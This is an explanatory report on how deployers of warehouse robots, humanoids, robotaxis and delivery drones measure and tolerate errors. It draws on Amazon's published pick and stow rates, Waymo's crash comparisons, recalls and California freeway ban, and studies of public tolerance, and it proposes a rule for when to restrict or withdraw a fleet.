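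The example warehouse could start with all 50 robots behind barriers, where a fall injures nobody but still counts in the test. If 300,000 hours pass without a fall, the warehouse could let five robots work among packers. Suppose the true rate is exactly at the limit, a worker is always beside each robot, and one fall in 100 is fatal, as in the pessimistic estimate. Five robots would then have a 1 in 500 chance of killing someone in a year, compared with 1 in 50 for all 50 robots.

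The small stage is safer because it involves fewer robots, but this also means evidence accumulates slowly. Five robots would take 15 years to log another 300,000 hours. Hours logged behind barriers are not a full substitute, because no packers are there to bump into the robots or drop things in their way. The decision to add more robots will therefore rest largely on evidence from stumbles, close approaches and fault injection.

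Updates also need to be released in stages. If a bad update makes robots fall once in 1,000 hours, a trial of five robots has a 95% chance of revealing it within about eight weeks. If it makes them fall once in 10,000 hours, which is still ten times the limit, the same trial takes a year and a half. A short trial on a few robots therefore catches only gross errors. During the trial, two versions also share the same aisles, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for procedures to ensure that different versions interact safely. If the old version steps left to let another robot pass and the new one steps right, the two will walk into each other, even though each version is safe on its own.

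Before a stage begins, the deployer should write down what will end it, because managers who have already promised higher output will explain away a fall. In the example warehouse, after one uncontrolled fall outside the barriers, every robot with the same balance program should go back behind the barriers until engineers have found the cause.

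## Error rates deployers accept in service

Companies seldom announce in advance what would make them stop their robots, so their service records are a better guide to the error rates they accept. However, a rate means little without its denominator and a definition of "error".

### Warehouse arms

Amazon's newest published figures for its warehouse arms come from test cells in which an arm lifts packages from a pile with suction cups and places them on small mobile robots. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the software over a million picks each. The arm failed to deliver the package in 2.23% of picks with the old version and 1.80% with the new one. It could try again if the package stayed on the conveyor or fell back onto it, but a person had to fetch packages that landed elsewhere.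 The published rate combines both kinds of failure, so it does not show how often people had to help. It also leaves out picks in which the arm lifted several packages at once, which rose slightly from 0.84% with the old version to 0.89% with the new one.

Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe a harder job in a working Amazon warehouse. Their robot pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, behind elastic bands that keep the contents from falling out. Human observers classified 100,000 attempts:

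| Outcome | Share of attempts | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.86% | The job is done |
| Not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The robot returns the item and can try again later |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% | Somebody has to deal with it |
| Other defect, such as an overhanging item | 0.82% | It may cause trouble when the shelves move |
| Damaged goods | 0.24% | Amazon bears the loss |

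The error rate is 14%, 4.8% or 0.24%, depending on the definition. The 4.8% rate is almost ten times the 0.5% in our invented example warehouse. In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At the robots' speed, each one drops about ten items an hour.

Amazon accepts some dropped items to save time. Its stowing robot carries on even when it detects that a band is blocking the shelf, because 60% of such attempts still succeed and the last step takes only a few seconds. Bands get in the way in 4.8% of attempts but cause 19% of the drops, so about 15% of these attempts end in a drop, compared with about 3% of the others. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change as the system grows. People stow more than 14 billion items a year for Amazon. If robots did 80% of that work and dropped items at the same overall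 rate, they would drop more than 400 million a year.

Amazon's design goal is for the robots to handle 80% of the items, leaving the rest to people. A worker first checks every item and removes unsuitable ones, such as liquids, so the success rate applies only to the remaining items.

Older figures from Amazon show how much success rates can vary within one company. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reported 98% success over more than 200 million packages in Amazon's warehouses. In a comparison of six methods on the same fleet, with more than a million picks for each, the best achieved 93.7%. Two suppliers' rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same goods and the same kind of trial. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) put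 the fleet's output at up to 6 million packages a day, so even a 98% success rate would mean up to 120,000 failed picks a day.

### Humanoids

Makers of humanoid robots publish hours and output more readily than errors. Agility Robotics' robots have worked 65,000 hours, all behind barriers. The company now has nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal, but the article gives no rate of falls or failed tasks. Customers have still placed about $300 million in multi-year orders.

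The American manufacturer Figure tested its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. In each cycle, a robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts. The targets were to place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but Figure does not state how the robots performed against them.

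The two targets are hard to meet together. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or about 240 in a ten-hour shift. At 99% success, two or three of those 240 would fail, and the robot would have to correct each one itself. The totals also work out to an average of 150 seconds per cycle, although BMW's line required 84. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line or recovering from errors, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which.

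BMW was satisfied enough to continue. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* reports that in June 2026 the company announced further work, using Figure's next model to arrange parts for the assembly line.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, so their harm rates are much better known. The comparison that Waymo makes with human drivers, over its 271.3 million driverless miles, counts crashes regardless of who caused them:

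| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo reported in February that its cars drive 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, they are involved in two or three injury crashes every week. The company, its passengers and the authorities accept this because human drivers would probably have had about 15 over the same distance.

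Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One possible weakness is that Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of human crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the difference.

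Other limits of the comparison between Waymo and human drivers are harder to remove. The average human driver includes people who are drunk or tired, so beating the average does not prove that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Police data on human drivers have the same limit, but it excludes crashes between other cars that swerve around a stopped robotaxi. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has had its most serious trouble with the authorities.

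### Recalls and the freeway ban

American carmakers have to recall vehicles with a safety defect even if a software update can fix it. Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones was its sixth, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Earlier recalls addressed problems including low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

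Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 entries into construction zones. Six cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

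*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That week, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

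Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, saying it would "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The California ban was Waymo's second halt on the state's freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. A second recall on the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

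The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the crash comparison does not include them. A car moving at speed among road workers is still a serious hazard, and a company that waited for a collision before acting would be relying on luck.

It is unclear how much the summer's software update helped. The 13 spring entries fell within 38 days and the 11 autumn incidents within 40, but Waymo had expanded its fleet and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The number of cars involved can also mislead, because seven of the spring entries happened on one day in one area, where several cars may have misread the same set of cones.

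### Sidewalk robots and delivery drones

Small delivery robots have caused fewer serious injuries than cars, but their public record consists mostly of reports of individual incidents. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh suspended a trial of Starship's sidewalk robots after Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had blocked a kerb ramp and left her stuck in the road. The robot was standing still, which is normally its safest state. In 2024, 404 Media reported that a Starship robot had knocked down an employee of Arizona State University.

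A falling or misdirected drone can do more damage. In 2022 a Wing delivery drone came down on power lines near Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. Amazon grounded its delivery drones for about two months in early 2025, after two crashed at a test site in Oregon. That October, two more Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona, and the company paused local flights for a few days.

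These incidents are not enough to calculate an error rate. That would require a complete count of crashes and injuries, and the number of trips or flight hours over which they occurred, but companies publicize their crashes less readily than their deliveries.

### How deployers live with errors

Most deployers cannot eliminate errors, so they limit the damage errors cause or keep people away from the robots. A barrier is the most direct way to keep people away, but it takes up space. Agility's chief business officer told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If the dimensions are in feet, the enclosures alone would cover 30,000 square feet.

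Low speed also limits the harm. A 35 kg sidewalk robot moving at 1.7 metres per second has about 50 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2,000 kg car at 18 metres per second has about 324,000 (illustrative figures). The robot can therefore hit people far more often than a car before it does the same harm. Even a slow robot, however, can injure a frail person by knocking them over.

Amazon's arms avoid many errors by doing the easy work first. The package-picking software ranks possible picks by their predicted chance of success. Taking the easiest package first often uncovers the others and makes them easier to pick. The stowing robot prioritizes shelves with free space, where 3.6% of attempts end in a defect, compared with 9.7% when it has to push other items aside.

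People are left with the items the robots cannot handle, which may be awkward or heavy, so a deployer should check whether injuries among those workers rise, even if the robots hurt nobody. Dividing the work can also protect people. Amazon gives its stowing robots the top shelves first, which spares workers from climbing step ladders and, Hudson and colleagues estimate, would make the workers 4.5% faster. A robot that drops nearly 4% of what it handles may therefore still make the warehouse safer.

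This works only if workers can pick up the dropped items safely. At ten drops an hour, a worker who entered the robot's cell for each one would be within reach of the arm every six minutes. It would be safer to let the items collect in a tray outside the cell, or to stop the arm and lock it out before fetching several at once.

Contracts can make the supplier share the cost of errors. Suppose the example warehouse pays a supplier 5 cents per tote, or $1 million a year, and deducts $1.90 for every task error (invented terms). At 0.5% errors, the supplier loses $190,000 of its annual fee. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would earn it an extra $152,000 a year, so it has a reason to improve the robots. But the contract has to define errors and specify who counts them, or the supplier may report fewer. The contract should not set a price for injuries this way.

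Insurance spreads the cost of rare accidents, but an insurer needs data to set the premium. Agility is developing a certification scheme for this purpose. "We need a way for insurers to understand the risk they are underwriting," its co-founder Jonathan Hurst says in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*. Insurance can pay for an injured worker's care and lost wages, but it makes the injury less likely only if the insurer demands better protection.

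### What people tolerate

People want machines to be much safer than the humans they replace. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people, asking some about human-driven cars and others about self-driving cars, at various levels of risk. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

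Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that people make such demands partly because most believe they drive better than average. A car that is merely safer than the average driver therefore does not seem safer to them than their own driving.

Waymo's own comparison puts its rate of injury crashes at about a sixth of the human rate, which would satisfy the first criterion but not the second. California still banned it from freeways, and officials cited a recurring failure that endangered road workers, who had not chosen to ride in the cars. A survey in which people give only an overall level of risk cannot capture such objections.

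People also react differently to different kinds of robot failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, the participants bet $2 of their pay either on the robot or on a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to +5 (sure of the robot). Participants who saw a failure changed their scores as follows:

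| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 |

The evidence that the type of failure affects trust is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.068, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Only about 30 people watched each failure, online and with nothing but their bets at stake. But if the pattern is real, it should worry deployers. The clumsy push reduced trust the most, although the bottle was still on the table and the robot could have tried again. Throwing away the flask did not reduce trust, and 42% of those who saw it thought the robot had succeeded. A warehouse worker might likewise complain about a robot that fumbles with totes and overlook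 one that smoothly puts insulin in the wrong lorry.

Trust also returned quickly. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people trusted it about as much as if it had never failed. After two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Two successes are almost no evidence about a rare failure, so a deployer should not take its staff's renewed confidence as a sign that the robot is safe again.

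### When to restrict or withdraw a fleet

A deployer therefore needs a rule that depends neither on public opinion nor on its own staff's mood. The following one looks at what could have happened as well as what did:

| Decision | When it applies | In the example warehouse (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The loss is reparable or purely financial, every protection worked, and the rate is within budget | A robot drops a tote of towels |
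| Restrict | A protection failed or the robot ignored one, but only in conditions that the deployer can recognise and avoid | A robot walks past a barrier into a closed aisle |
| Withdraw | The failure caused or could cause permanent harm, and the deployer does not know its cause or cannot avoid the conditions | A robot falls outside the barriers for no known reason |

A restriction should start the same day and end only when the deployer has evidence that the fix works. If the failure recurs even once, the restriction should resume.

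Amazon's dropped items fall under the first row, provided nobody gets hurt collecting them. Waymo's response to a flooded road in April 2026 falls under the second. An empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used its maps and weather controls that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It decided on a recall four days later, while still working on a permanent fix. Waymoed the restriction after a single incident because the next car might have had passengers.

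Waymo reacted differently to a problem with school buses in 2025, keeping its cars on the road while it fixed the software. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. After a software update, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly, then drove on because the software classified them as being in the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and every car had the corrected software by 17 November. In the meantime, the cars received 12 citations but hit nobody.

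Under the rule, Waymo should have kept its cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day as soon as it understood the problem. Waymo points out that its sensors could still detect people while the cars passed the bus, but a child can run out from in front of a bus where no sensor on the car can see her, which is why the law requires drivers to wait. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo also considered how often human drivers break the same law, but that doesn't justify keeping its cars on those routes either.

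The construction zones are the clearest test of the clause on recurrence. Waymo restricted its cars promptly in May, but it let them keep using freeways for several weeks after the first new incidents in October. If it had reinstated the restriction after the first of those incidents, three cars would not have driven into the closed lanes on 9 November.

Cruise's 2023 crash warranted withdrawing the whole fleet, because any of the company's cars could have dragged a trapped person in the same way on any street. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. The rule would have grounded the fleet the morning after the crash, until Cruise corrected the software.

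Withdrawing robots from service too readily also causes harm. If human drivers took over the 4 million miles Waymo drives each week, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week, judging by Waymo's own figures. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow restriction to grounding the whole fleet. It does not justify Waymo's freeway service, because the comparison behind the figure excludes freeways, and fewer crashes in the city would not make up for the danger to a road worker when a car drives through a closed lane.

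A warehouse rarely faces this dilemma, because it can move its robots back behind barriers and keep most of their output.

### What deployers seldom publish

The records that would best test this rule are mostly private. Near misses can reveal danger before anyone gets hurt, but companies usually disclose them only when a regulator asks or a bystander films one. Figure says it logged every intervention at BMW but does not publish the number. The severe-injury reports that American employers file omit how many hours the robots worked, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them.

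A buyer can ask for these figures before signing a contract. The supplier of a two-legged robot should state the hours its robots have worked with and without barriers, every fall and its cause, how often people had to step in, and how often someone was within reach when a robot stumbled. It should also report injuries to the people who clean, repair and rescue the robots.
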